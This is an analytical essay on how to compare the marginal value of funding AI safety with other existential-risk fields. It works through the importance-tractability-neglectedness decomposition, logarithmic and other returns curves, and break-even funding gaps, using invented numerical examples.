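# Marginal returns in AI safety and other existential-risk work under different returns curves

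## Comparing the next dollar across existential risks

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. AI safety researchers try to keep advanced AI systems from causing such a catastrophe. Others try to prevent nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, or look for ways to feed people if harvests fail worldwide. People who estimate these risks often give AI the highest probability, but some of the other fields have far smaller budgets. A funder has more to gain from lowering the larger risk, but the smaller field may have more cheap work still undone.

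Suppose AI has a 10% probability of causing an existential catastrophe and AI safety spends $1 billion a year, while another risk has a probability of 0.1% and the field working on it spends $10 million a year. AI then has 100 times the risk and 100 times the funding, so it is hard to tell from these figures which field should get the next dollar.

The next dollar does equal good in both fields if 1% more money removes the same share of the risk in each. Suppose that share is one ten-thousandth. For AI safety, 1% more is $10 million, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. For the small field, it is $100,000, which lowers the chance by 0.00001 percentage points. Both come to 0.0001 percentage points per million dollars. If a million dollars instead removes the same share of the risk in either field, regardless of the field's existing funding, a dollar for AI safety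 does 100 times as much good. Under other assumptions, a dollar does more good in the small field. The hundredfold differences in risk and funding don't determine which assumption is right.

The *risk ratio* is the estimated probability of existential catastrophe from AI divided by that from another risk. The *funding gap* is spending on AI safety divided by spending on the other risk. Both are 100 in the invented pair. A *returns curve* gives the share of a risk removed at each level of spending. *Tractability* is the share of a risk that a given proportional increase in spending removes. The increase is usually a doubling, but a smaller one, such as 1%, makes the arithmetic easier.

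The *marginal return* is the reduction in existential risk that the next unit of spending buys. The average return is the total reduction so far divided by total spending. It can be a poor guide to the next dollar, because a field that has achieved a lot may have few cheap opportunities left. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, illustrated this with a goldfield in a 2016 talk, *Prospecting for Gold*. The first people to arrive pick nuggets off the ground, later arrivals need shovels, and after that it takes heavy machinery. His example from AI safety is that the first book on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) matters much more than the 101st.

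### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

People who compare causes usually break the marginal return into three factors: importance, tractability and neglectedness. The scheme began informally, without a formula. In May 2013 the charity evaluator GiveWell (2013) said its research project GiveWell Labs would look for causes where philanthropic funding was unusually low relative to the problem's importance and tractability. Staff planned to spend about 20 hours on a first look at each candidate, asking what the problem was, what anyone could do about it and who else was working on it. GiveWell Labs later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

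The encyclopedia entry on the scheme, EA Forum's *ITN framework*, credits the informal version to Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell and the quantitative one to Cotton-Barratt, in late 2014. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours took up the quantitative version and built a scoring system on it. With its definitions written out, the decomposition is:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

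Multiplying the three terms cancels "% of problem solved" between importance and tractability, and "% increase in resources" between tractability and neglectedness. This leaves good done per extra dollar.

If we treat all existential catastrophes as about equally bad, the importance of an existential risk is its probability, P, because solving the whole problem eliminates that probability.

In February 2017, 80,000 Hours replaced its qualitative score for tractability with the share of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve, a change it described as making the model mathematically clean. The three factors multiply to the marginal return only when the increase in resources is small, and a doubling is not small, though it is easier to picture than a 1% increase. One doubling removes about 70 times as much risk as a 1% increase if every doubling removes the same share of the risk,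 and 100 times as much if every dollar does. An estimate for a doubling therefore already reflects part of the returns curve. P and tractability must also refer to the same risk. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* measures tractability as the fraction of the *remaining* problem that a doubling would solve, so P should be the probability that remains with today's work under way.

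Neglectedness, in this formal sense, is one divided by current spending. An extra dollar increases a $10 million budget by one ten-millionth and a $1 billion budget by one billionth. Cotton-Barratt prefers the word "uncrowdedness", because people also use "neglected" to mean that a cause deserves more than it gets, which is what the comparison is supposed to determine. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* gives an example of funding out of proportion to the size of the problem. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but attracts roughly 100 times the research funding. If the two were equally tractable, the next dollar for tuberculosis research would prevent about twelve times as many deaths as the next dollar for cancer research.

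The spending gap between two fields can depend on whether we compare annual spending or the total to date. 80,000 Hours scores annual spending. Cotton-Barratt's 2014 essay, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, starts from the total, then shows how the two relate when a budget grows at a steady rate. A field growing at 50% a year has spent three times its current annual budget so far, while one growing at 5% a year has spent 21 times its current budget. If AI safety were the fast grower in the invented pair and the other field the slow one, a 100-fold gap in annual spending would be about a 14-fold gap in total spending.

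Written with calculus, the decomposition is one line. Let W be spending and X the share of the risk removed. The marginal return is P × dX/dW, and

P × dX/dW = P × (dX ÷ dW/W) × 1/W

where dW/W is the proportional increase in spending. Dividing this expression for AI by the same expression for the other risk gives the comparison that matters here:

AI's marginal return ÷ the other field's = (risk ratio ÷ funding gap) × (AI's tractability ÷ the other field's tractability)

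In the invented pair the risk ratio and the funding gap cancel, so the ratio of tractabilities is the whole answer.

The 80,000 Hours scoring system, which awards two points for each factor of ten, gives the same result by addition. Eliminating a 10% extinction risk scores 16 for scale, and the field's $1 billion budget scores 4 for neglectedness. The other field scores 12 for its 0.1% risk and 8 for its $10 million budget. Each field has 20 points before solvability, the organisation's word for tractability, is added. 80,000 Hours treats a difference of three points or fewer as a close call and becomes reasonably confident at four, which is a factor of 100. One field would therefore have to be 100 times as tractable as the other for 80,000 Hours to be reasonably confident in ranking it higher.

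### The identity and the assumption

Cotton-Barratt rightly calls his factorisation "mathematically trivial", because it multiplies and divides by the same quantities. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) describes the bare version as "assumption-free" for the same reason. The factorisation holds for any returns curve, provided tractability is taken at the field's present budget. But it gives a funder no new information, because anyone who knows the present budget and the tractability at that budget already knows the effect of the next dollar.

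If tractability is estimated at the present budget, an error in the spending figure cancels out. Suppose an analyst decides that the small field spends $20 million rather than $10 million, because some adjacent work should count. Neglectedness halves, but a 1% increase in spending is now $200,000 rather than $100,000, so it removes twice as much of the risk and tractability doubles. 80,000 Hours relies on this when it counts only money aimed directly at a problem and lowers the solvability score where there is a lot of indirect work. The spending figure does matter when the tractability estimate comes from another source and isn't adjusted as the budget figure changes.

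The decomposition becomes a claim about the world once someone holds tractability fixed, but writers often conflate two assumptions that do this. The first is that a field's tractability stays constant as its spending grows. This implies *logarithmic returns*, in which every doubling of spending removes the same share of the risk. The second is that two fields have equal tractability at their present budgets. Neither assumption implies the other. For example, two fields can both have logarithmic returns while a doubling of spending removes 5% of one risk and 0.1% of the other.

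MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, show what goes wrong with constant tractability on other curves. On a logarithmic curve tractability is a fixed number that reflects how hard the problem is. On a straight line, where every dollar achieves the same, it rises in proportion to the work already done. Here are two invented curves that agree at a budget of $10 million (shares of the risk removed, rounded):

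| Annual spending | Logarithmic: 1% more money | Logarithmic: next $1 million | Straight line: 1% more money | Straight line: next $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| $100 million | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

On the straight line the problem has become ten times as "tractable", although a million dollars buys the same progress as before. The fall in neglectedness offsets the rise, so the decomposition still gives the right answer, but the terms no longer mean what a reader would expect. MacAskill and colleagues suggest a different split. One factor is how easy the whole problem is, measured as full progress divided by the total work needed to solve it. The other is leverage, which is what the next unit of work achieves divided by what the average unit achieves over that whole course. On a straight line leverage is one at every budget. This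 split is easier to interpret, but it requires an estimate of the total work needed, and for most existential risks nobody has a good one.

The case for treating tractability as roughly equal between fields comes mainly from Cotton-Barratt's 2014 essay. He modelled research on a problem of unknown difficulty and found that an extra dollar is worth kB/z, where B is the benefit of a solution, z the resources spent so far and k a constant. These line up with importance, neglectedness and tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the three factors, and he took the match as some evidence that they are robust. I'd put less weight on it than he does, 

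because the model starts from the assumption that the chance of success per dollar falls as 1/z. With k constant, that is already the logarithmic case.

His argument about the size of k is more useful. In the model, k equals p ÷ ln(y/z), where p is the probability of having a solution by the time total spending reaches y. Because of the logarithm, if one person thinks a solution needs 100 times the work done so far and another thinks it needs a million times, their values of k differ only threefold. Cotton-Barratt concludes that tractability will seldom shift the answer by more than about a factor of ten, and so usually matters less than scale or neglectedness. He makes exceptions for problems that are probably impossible, such as a perpetual motion machine, and for those certain to remain unsolved for a long time, such as sending people to other stars. A factor of ten is small beside ratios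 of 100, but in the invented pair those ratios cancel, so a factor of ten in tractability would decide the comparison.

### Where the shape of the curve matters

If a funder knew the slope of each field's returns curve at its current budget, they could ignore the rest of the curve when deciding where to give one more dollar. In practice, the rest of the curve matters in three ways.

One possible error is reusing a tractability estimate from one field in another. Nobody can observe how much of an existential risk a 1% budget increase removes. 80,000 Hours says solvability is typically the hardest factor to score, and that the scores usually rest on judgement where progress depends on new techniques. Coefficient Giving has also found tractability hard to assess over the medium term and now gives it somewhat less weight. An analyst who has an estimate for one field (a doubling might remove 1%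 of the risk, say) will therefore be inclined to reuse it for another. If both fields lie on the same logarithmic curve, the estimate still holds even though their budgets differ. If they lie on the same straight line, it is wrong by the ratio of their budgets, a factor of 100 in the invented pair. The difficulty of measuring tractability is a reason for wide error bars, but it isn't evidence that two fields are equally tractable.

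Suppose AI safety's budget later doubles to $2 billion while the other field's stays at $10 million. With constant tractability, the marginal return in AI safety halves, and the tie becomes a two-to-one advantage for the small field. With linear returns, the tie remains. Future funding also matters. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues for doing work earlier, other things equal, and for working on risks that might come early, partly because more people will work on these risks in future and extra work brings diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours says it has no general method for counting future effort, and suggests considering both a field's current resources and how they are likely to change.

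Some grants are too large to treat as marginal. Before Coefficient Giving launched its Lead Exposure Action Fund in 2024, philanthropists spent about $10–15 million a year on lead poisoning. The fund put in $42 million in its first year. If returns were logarithmic and the new money came on top of the old, the average dollar of that $42 million did somewhat less than half as much good as the first. The same effect applies to the invented pair of fields, where the next dollar would do equal good in either. A $10 million grant adds 1% to AI safety's budget but doubles the small field's. With equal tractability and logarithmic returns, the average dollar of the grant does about 69% as much good as the first in the small field and more than 99% as much in AI safety, so the whole grant does about 1.4 times as much good in AI safety. If early dollars achieve little until a field reaches a working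 size, the same grant could instead do more good in the small field.

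## Logarithmic returns and the gap they require

Nobody has measured an existential risk falling as spending on it rose, so the case for logarithmic returns rests on how research fields tend to work. Cotton-Barratt made that case in 2014 for fields that consist of many separate problems, after modelling a single problem of unknown difficulty. He calls the result the law of logarithmic returns, though he means "law" only as a good first approximation, as in Moore's law.

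### A field of many separate problems

Every problem in such a field has a difficulty, meaning the work it takes to solve it, and a benefit. Cotton-Barratt assumes that difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, so about as many problems cost between $1 million and $10 million to solve as between $10 million and $100 million. He also assumes that hard problems aren't systematically worth more or less than easy ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the next best. If one were, progress would come in a jump that no smooth curve could describe.

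Suppose people solve the easiest problems first, and a problem's benefit doesn't depend on its difficulty. They finish a group of problems that cost about $1 million each, then move on to an equally large group that cost about $2 million each. The second group costs twice as much but does about as much good, and the next group costs twice as much again. Each group costs about as much as all the earlier groups put together, so finishing it roughly doubles the field's total spending. Each doubling therefore produces about the same benefit, so returns are logarithmic.

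The logarithmic result depends on the assumption about benefits. If problems twice as hard were also worth twice as much, every dollar would achieve the same amount and returns would be linear. If the easiest breakthroughs were also the most valuable, which Cotton-Barratt says is sometimes true, returns would fall faster than logarithmically.

People don't always know which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt compares three ways of choosing what to work on. Researchers who knew every cost and benefit would start with the problem that has the highest ratio of benefit to cost. Those who knew only the costs would start with the easiest problem. Those who knew neither would work on every problem in parallel with equal resources. Real researchers know something, so he expects their results to lie between those of the fully informed and the ignorant.

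His numerical example has 100 problems of equal benefit. The first takes 1 unit of work and each later one takes 5% more than the one before, so the last takes 125 units and the whole set about 2,610. (Cotton-Barratt gives a total of 2,484, which leaves out the last problem.) Because the benefits are equal, starting with the easiest problem is also the best order. He reports the parallel results at 1,000 and 2,000 units, and the other entries here follow from the same set-up:

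| Work done so far | Problems solved, easiest first | Problems solved, all in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 250 units | 53 | 21 |
| 500 units | 66 | 38 |
| 1,000 units | 80 | 58 |
| 2,000 units | 94 | 81 |

When the problems are tackled easiest first, each doubling of work solves another 13 or 14, very close to the logarithmic pattern. Working on them in parallel solves 17, 20 and 23 with successive doublings, so returns fall more slowly than logarithmically. Cotton-Barratt shows the same result with the value of the next unit of work, which would halve between 1,000 and 2,000 units on a logarithmic curve. In the parallel case it falls only by a factor of about 1.4, because the same effort is concentrated on fewer and fewer unsolved problems. When he extends the list to 200 problems, leaving many more unsolved at that stage, the factor rises to 1.9.

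He doubts that this distortion matters much in practice, because new questions usually arise as real fields grow. That seems right for AI safety, where new kinds of AI system bring new problems. It may be less true of a field with a short, fixed list of tasks.

A funder who pays for the most cost-effective work first and gradually lowers the cost-effectiveness bar can also get logarithmic returns. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the exact condition, which is that halving the bar always doubles the total amount the funder can spend above it. The effect of the next dollar then falls in inverse proportion to total spending. Cotton-Barratt's 100 problems roughly meet this condition, since halving the bar means accepting problems twice as hard, which about doubles the total cost of all the problems above the bar. If halving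 the bar more than doubles the amount the funder can spend, returns fall more slowly.

Which case applies to a real field is an open question. In a comment on that post, Cotton-Barratt says he still finds his model appealing as a description of how hard it is to find research breakthroughs. But he says there could be very many opportunities to fund mediocre research, especially if a funder advertises that it will pay for such work. The post also reports that Coefficient Giving, citing Cotton-Barratt's model, described its default view of returns to grantmaking as logarithmic.

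### The beginning and end of a field

The approximation is inaccurate at both the start and the end of a field's life. After 2,610 units of work, all 100 problems are solved and more money achieves nothing, but a logarithmic curve keeps rising.

The beginning of the curve matters more for a comparison with small fields. Under logarithmic returns, the effect of the next dollar is inversely proportional to spending, so it grows without limit as spending approaches zero. *Against neglectedness*, an essay criticising 80,000 Hours' framework, objects that the organisation's definition of solvability involves dividing by zero for any problem that nobody has worked on. The formula can also mislead in a field with only a little money.

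In the 100-problem example, with the easiest first, the number of problems solved follows the logarithm of (work done + 20 units). After 1,000 units of work, the extra 20 hardly matters. After only 20, the next unit solves about half a problem, while the plain logarithmic law predicts a whole one. Cotton-Barratt says that returns may be higher than the law predicts early in a field and lower late. His example fits this for total progress: 14 problems are solved after 20 units, while a curve fitted to the mature field and extended backwards gives none. But the law overstates what the next unit of work achieves early on, so a funder who applies it to a tiny field will overrate that field.

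This early phase lasts longer when the problem is larger. With ten times as many problems at every level of difficulty, the 20 units become 200. *Against neglectedness* similarly argues that returns should diminish more slowly in larger problems. It compares building a robust system of global governance with eliminating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. Governance has far more sub-problems at any given difficulty, so it takes more work to get through the easy ones. In Cotton-Barratt's model, returns diminish more slowly in the larger field only early on. Later, a doubling solves the same share of the problems in either field, provided their difficulties span the same range.

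A field can also be too small for its money to buy anything useful. A commenter on a post about tractability says that going from $1 million to $2 million gave no appreciable chance of developing a COVID vaccine and getting it to billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion did. The commenter calls logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", a starting assumption for people who know little about a problem's structure. That description fits the single-problem model better than the many-problems model, which predicts that progress will follow the curve.

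### Rescher's law

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a law of logarithmic returns for science in his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*. Cotton-Barratt credits him, but found the book only after developing his own model, which led him to better search terms. Rescher reasoned in the opposite direction, from data to curve. He observed that first-rate discoveries came at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially. If resources double every 15 years, say, and each 15-year period brings the same number of discoveries, then each doubling brings the same number too. Rescher attributed the pattern to the limits of scientific instruments, an explanation that Cotton-Barratt thinks can apply only in fairly restricted fields.

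In *Epistemetrics*, a later book on measuring knowledge, Rescher names the law after the historian Edward Gibbon. In the version about knowledge itself, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, knowledge grows as the logarithm of the available information, so exponential growth in information brings only linear growth in knowledge.

The result depends on what counts as progress. A review of *Epistemetrics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions Rescher's use of citations to measure importance, since authors may cite someone at length to discredit them. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested the law on 19th-century mathematics and physics by counting first-rate contributors. He confirmed it except in the early phases of the disciplines, where a square-root curve seemed to fit better.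 On a square-root curve, each doubling achieves about 41% more than the one before. For new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics, however, he found constant or increasing returns. For existential risk, the relevant measure is the probability of catastrophe, and nobody knows whether it follows the count of great discoveries or the count of theorems.

When a field has a good measure of progress, logarithmic returns make its tractability easy to estimate. Cotton-Barratt's example is medical research. If investment grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, then each 3% increase in resources adds 0.6 months. A similar calculation for nuclear war or AI would need a record of how much past work had lowered the risk each year, and no such record exists.

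### The break-even gap

Let P be the probability of catastrophe, W the spending so far and s the share of the risk that a doubling of spending removes. Under logarithmic returns, the marginal return is

P × s ÷ (0.69 × W)

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2 and converts a share per doubling into a rate per dollar. Apart from that constant, this is risk times tractability divided by spending.

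The next dollar does equal good in two fields when this expression is the same for both. The 0.69 cancels, which leaves:

break-even gap = risk ratio × (AI's tractability ÷ the other field's tractability)

The next dollar does more good in the other field if the actual funding gap is larger than this, and in AI safety if it is smaller. If two risks are equally tractable but one is 100 times less likely, the next dollar should go to the less likely one only if work on it receives less than a hundredth of the other's funding.

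In the previous section's example, AI risk is 10% with a budget of $1 billion, and the other risk is 0.1% with a budget of $10 million. If doubling spending removes 10% of either risk, doubling AI safety's budget would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. A further $1 million is only 0.1% of that budget, or 0.00144 of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, so it lowers the chance by 0.00144 percentage points. Doubling the small field's budget would lower the chance by 0.01 percentage points, but $1 million is 10% of that budget, or 0.1375 of a doubling, so it lowers the chance by 0.00138 percentage points. Both reductions are about 0.0014 percentage points, or one chance in 70,000. The small field's is slightly lower because $1 million is a large enough share of its budget for returns to diminish noticeably as the money is spent.

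The 10% is a round number and could easily be far too high. If the true figure were 1% in both fields, both results would be a tenth as large and the comparison would be unchanged. Changing an input for only one of the fields breaks the tie:

| Change to the example | Break-even gap | Actual gap | Where the next dollar does more good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | Equal |
| AI risk is 3% | 30 | 100 | Other field, by 3.3 times |
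| Other risk is 0.01% | 1,000 | 100 | AI safety, by 10 times |
| AI safety spends $3 billion | 100 | 300 | Other field, by 3 times |
| Other field spends $50 million | 100 | 20 | AI safety, by 5 times |
| A doubling removes 2% of the AI risk | 20 | 100 | Other field, by 5 times |
| A doubling removes 1% of the other risk | 1,000 | 100 | AI safety, by 10 times |

Each input has a proportional effect, so a threefold error in a risk estimate matters as much as a threefold error in a budget. Errors also multiply. For example, two fairly modest changes in the same direction could put the AI risk at 3% and the share of it that a doubling removes at only 2%. The break-even gap would then be 6, and the next dollar would do about 17 times as much good in the other field.

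The derivation from many problems also concerns all the work done so far, whereas the example uses annual budgets. With the growth rates from the previous section (50% a year for AI safety and 5% for the other field), total spending on AI safety is only about 14 times that of the other field. The next dollar then does about seven times as much good in AI safety as in the other field, instead of the same amount in both.

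In the row where the other risk is 0.01%, AI safety keeps its advantage until its budget reaches $10 billion, a thousand times the other field's. Under the same rule, a funder with enough money to set both budgets would divide it in proportion to risk times tractability. Even a field with a much smaller risk would get some money, because its first dollars would be very productive.

### Are fields about equally tractable?

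The simple version of the rule, in which the break-even gap equals the risk ratio, holds only if the two fields are equally tractable. Cotton-Barratt's many-problems model gives some reason to expect that they roughly are. In the model, a field's tractability depends on how many doublings of difficulty separate its easiest problem from its hardest. His 100 problems span a factor of 125 in difficulty, or about seven doublings, so each doubling of spending solves about 14% of them. His 200 problems span a factor of about 16,000, or 14 doublings, so each doubling of spending solves about 7%. Even if the hardest problem in a field were a trillion times as hard as the easiest, each doubling of spending would still solve about 2.5%. This makes it difficult for one field in the model to be much more than ten times as tractable as another.

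But that calculation assumes that solving every problem in the field would eliminate the whole risk. If half the chance of nuclear war came from political decisions that funded work could not influence, every figure for that field would be half as large. The model also assumes that neither field is near the beginning or end of its range.

Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, gives a more direct argument. He opens with an imagined conversation in which one person thinks cause A is 300 times larger than cause B. The other replies that A might be 100 times less tractable, so B should get about a third as much money as A. Kwa thinks the second person's claim is much stronger than it seems.

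Kwa's baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would have only a 1% chance per doubling, so it would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach 10%. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in theory are easier than that. With 1,000 times the resources, he says, humanity would have a much better than 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. A single doubling would almost completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and such opportunities rarely stay open if they are also important and neglected. This leaves a range from 1% to 100% per doubling, a factor of 100.

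Kwa also lists the ways a problem can fall outside the range. Returns may be far from logarithmic, as with clearing rubbish from a backyard, where the cost is roughly proportional to the amount removed. The problem may be impossible. Or there may be no plan of attack. The mathematician Richard Hamming gave this as the reason he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity.

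Some people put AI safety in the last group. A commenter on Kwa's post cites Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, as saying that the institute saw no promising approach to the core of the problem. Many AI safety researchers would disagree, but anyone who accepts that view should assign AI safety a much lower tractability than Kwa's baseline, and therefore a much lower break-even gap.

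Another commenter asked whether Kwa had assumed his conclusion. Kwa replied that he had assumed something that implies it: tractability doesn't change much with neglectedness. That assumption implies constant tractability within a field, but it doesn't set the limits of 1% and 100%. Those come from his intuition about what 1,000 times the resources could do, which is easier to apply to some fields than others. For the small field in the example, 1,000 times the budget is $10 billion a year, and it seems reasonable to expect that this would remove at least 10% of most risks. For AI safety, it is $1 trillion a year, and it is very hard to say what researchers could do with that much money or whether there would be enough of them to spend it.

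Past failure can also push a problem below the lower limit. In the discussion under Kwa's post, one person argues that a student who has spent 100 hours on a maths problem without success should still expect more than a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100, because there might be some trick. Another replies that less than 1% is reasonable if the student has tried every tool they have and can't learn new ones. Researchers can usually learn new methods, so the first view seems to fit most existential-risk work better. It fits less well when a field's main method is asking governments to do something they have repeatedly refused.

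Even if Kwa is right, a hundredfold range is too wide to settle the comparison, and it applies to each field separately. If AI safety and the other field could each be anywhere between 1% and 100% per doubling, the ratio between them could be anywhere from one hundredth to 100. With a risk ratio of 100, the break-even gap could then be anywhere between 1 and 10,000. Fixing AI safety at the 10% baseline narrows this to between 10 and 1,000, which still includes the actual gap of 100 in the example.

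Extreme tractability ratios are less likely than moderate ones, since they need one field to be near the top of the range and the other near the bottom. If every value in the range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale and the two fields are independent, their tractabilities have a 50% chance of differing by more than a factor of about four and a 25% chance of differing by more than a factor of ten. A funder therefore has little reason to favour either field without specific evidence about tractability when the risk ratio and the funding gap are within a factor of four of each other. A difference of a factor of 100 can be enough to choose between the fields, as long as neither is one of Kwa's exceptions.

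A typical tractability figure can also mislead when the risk estimate covers more than the field works on. Suppose eight of the ten percentage points of AI risk come from causes that AI safety researchers can't affect, such as a government deliberately using a well-behaved AI system to seize permanent power. The relevant risk is then 2% and the break-even gap is 20. An analyst who keeps the full 10% and still assumes that a doubling removes a tenth of it overstates the return fivefold. This mistake is easy to make with broad definitions, because including risks that the field can't reduce raises a problem's importance, but analysts often leave the assumed tractability unchanged.

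### Funding gaps as evidence about tractability

The funding gap may be a sign that cheap work remains to be done in the smaller field, but it may also be evidence that the field's tractability is low. Other funders may have looked at the field and decided that it was hopeless. If so, a newcomer who assumed average tractability would be making a mistake that better-informed people had avoided.

A short model makes the objection precise. Suppose other funders spend r on a field and achieve (T + u) × ln r. T stands for the importance and tractability that a newcomer can see. The hidden part, u, is positive for fields that are better than they look and negative for fields that are worse, and it averages zero among fields that look alike. The next dollar achieves (T + u) ÷ r. A newcomer doesn't know u, so the best they can do is

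expected marginal return = (T + average u among fields with the same T and r) × 1/r

If other funders choose for reasons unrelated to u, the average u is zero at every level of spending. The expected marginal return is then T ÷ r, so a field with a tenth of the money offers ten times the expected return, which is the usual argument for funding neglected fields.

If other funders know something about u, they give more to the fields where it is high. Poorly funded fields then have a below-average u. Write n for neglectedness, 1/r. The rate at which the expected return rises with n is

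T + average u + n × (change in average u per unit of n)

The last term is negative because more neglected fields tend to have worse hidden qualities. Neglectedness still helps on average, but less than it seems to.

In the extreme case, every other funder is fully informed and shares the newcomer's values. These funders move money between fields until (T + u) ÷ r is the same everywhere, so the size of a field's budget no longer predicts how much good the next dollar will do. Fields with no funding are worse than the rest, since these funders would otherwise have supported them.

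The objection is less damaging in this example than it first appears. Informed funders who put AI risk at 100 times the other risk, and found the two fields equally tractable, would give AI safety 100 times as much money, so only a gap above 100 would be evidence that the small field is less tractable. If the small field had just $1 million, the gap would be 1,000, and the simple rule would give its next dollar a tenfold advantage. Fully informed funders would create that gap only if the field were a tenth as tractable as AI safety, which would remove the advantage. If expected tractability fell only with the square root of the factor by which the gap exceeds 100, the advantage would be about threefold. The break-even gap is still 100 in each case, but a gap above or below it is weaker evidence of which field offers the better return than it would be under the simple rule.

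The objection also applies to 80,000 Hours' solvability scores, which hardly varied between problems when critics examined them. If informed funders avoid intractable fields, neglected problems should be less solvable on average. Giving every problem a similar solvability score then makes neglected ones look better than they are.

The usual reply is that funders often ignore a field for reasons unrelated to whether the work would succeed. They may care less than the newcomer about the people it would help, or have no incentive to help them. In the model, let ΔV be the difference between how much other funders value a cause and how much the newcomer does, and suppose it is unrelated to u. The part of a field's neglect that ΔV explains is then not evidence that u is low, and the expected return rises with it at the full rate, T. A funder should therefore ask why a field is neglected and give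 the gap its full weight only where different values or incentives explain it.

Existential-risk work seems to fit this reply well, because most of the people it would protect haven't been born and can't pay for it or vote. But this is true of AI, nuclear war and pandemics alike, so it explains why all of these fields are small compared with the rest of public spending, but not why one is smaller than another. Explaining that takes a difference in incentives between the fields. For example, AI companies may pay for safety research partly because it makes their products more reliable, while nobody has a similar commercial reason to plan for a worldwide loss of harvests. A gap with this cause would not be evidence against the smaller field. The gap would be more worrying if the same few foundations had studied both fields and still chosen to give one much less.

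Some evidence also suggests that charitable money doesn't closely follow impact. *Against neglectedness* counts 76 animal charities on Wikipedia's UK list and finds only four that appear to focus on factory farming, which its author thinks most effective altruists would consider the most important near-term animal cause. Many donors to the other 72 probably just care more about pets or wildlife, so the count is a better example of different values than of bad information. Either way, a newcomer who cares about farmed animals shouldn't take the lack of money as a sign that the work is hopeless.

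Kwa's range limits how much the objection can explain. If tractability varies by no more than a factor of 100, low tractability can't fully explain why a field receives a thousandth of what informed funders would give it at average tractability, unless the field is one of his exceptions. A commenter on his post may have found such an exception in work on adapting to extreme heat, where they looked for organisations to fund and couldn't find any.

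## Returns that fall faster or slower than logarithmically

Under logarithmic returns, doubling a field's spending halves the value of its next dollar. In some kinds of work the value may fall more slowly than that, and in others faster. One formula covers all of these cases:

marginal return = P × c × W^−η

P is the probability of catastrophe and W is spending, as before. The constant c reflects how productive the work is. The exponent η (eta) is the *curvature*, which determines how fast the marginal return falls as spending grows. Each doubling of spending divides the marginal return by 2^η.

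When η is 0, every dollar produces the same amount of progress. When η is 0.5, total progress grows with the square root of spending, so a field needs four times the money to make twice as much progress. When η is 1, returns are logarithmic, which the many-problems model in the previous section predicts. When η is above 1, total progress approaches a fixed limit as spending grows.

The curvature η depends on what opportunities are available. Returns are logarithmic when halving a funder's cost-effectiveness bar doubles the amount they can spend. For other curvatures, the algebra in *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* implies that halving the bar multiplies the amount by 2^(1/η), so it quadruples when η is 0.5 and rises by only about 40% when η is 2. Curvature is therefore low in a field with a lot of mediocre work available, and high in one with a few very good projects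 and little else worth funding. Like the logarithmic law, the formula describes only the middle of a field's life.

### The break-even gap at different curvatures

The next dollar does equal good in both fields when P × c × W^−η is the same for each. If c and η are the same in both, c cancels, and the funding gap raised to the power η must equal the risk ratio. This gives:

break-even gap = (risk ratio)^(1/η)

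| Curvature η | Fall in marginal return when spending doubles | Break-even gap, risk ratio 10 | Break-even gap, risk ratio 100 | Break-even gap, risk ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant returns) | 0% | None | None | None |
| 0.5 (square root) | 29% | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 50% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 65% | 4.6 | 22 | 100 |
| 2 | 75% | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |

With constant returns, the next dollar does more good in the field with the higher risk, however much more funding that field already has. In the running example, where AI safety has 100 times the risk and 100 times the money, its next dollar does ten times as much good as the other field's if η is 0.5, and a tenth as much if η is 1.5.

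Curvature also determines which estimates most need to be accurate. A threefold error in the risk ratio changes the break-even gap ninefold at η = 0.5, but by a factor of only 1.7 at η = 2. Errors in spending matter more when η is higher. If the true funding gap is twice the estimate, the small field's relative advantage is larger than estimated by a factor of 1.4 at η = 0.5 and a factor of four at η = 2.

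A funder who could set both budgets would use the same ratio to divide the money. If the funder had $1.01 billion to spend and the risk ratio were 100, the smaller risk would get about $100,000 at η = 0.5, $10 million at η = 1 and $92 million at η = 2.

### The condition that both fields share a curve

All of these results depend on the strong assumption that c is the same in both fields. Under this assumption, if AI safety had only $10 million, its next dollar would remove the same share of AI risk as the small field's next dollar now removes of the other risk.

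Suppose we know that 1% more money for AI safety, or $10 million, removes 0.1% of AI risk. If the small field lies on the same curve, we can work out what 1% more money, or $100,000, must do there:

| Curvature η | Share of the other risk that 1% more money removes | Where the next dollar does more good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | AI safety, by 100 times |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | AI safety, by 10 times |
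| 1 | 0.1% | Equal |
| 1.5 | 1% | Other field, by 10 times |
| 2 | 10% | Other field, by 100 times |

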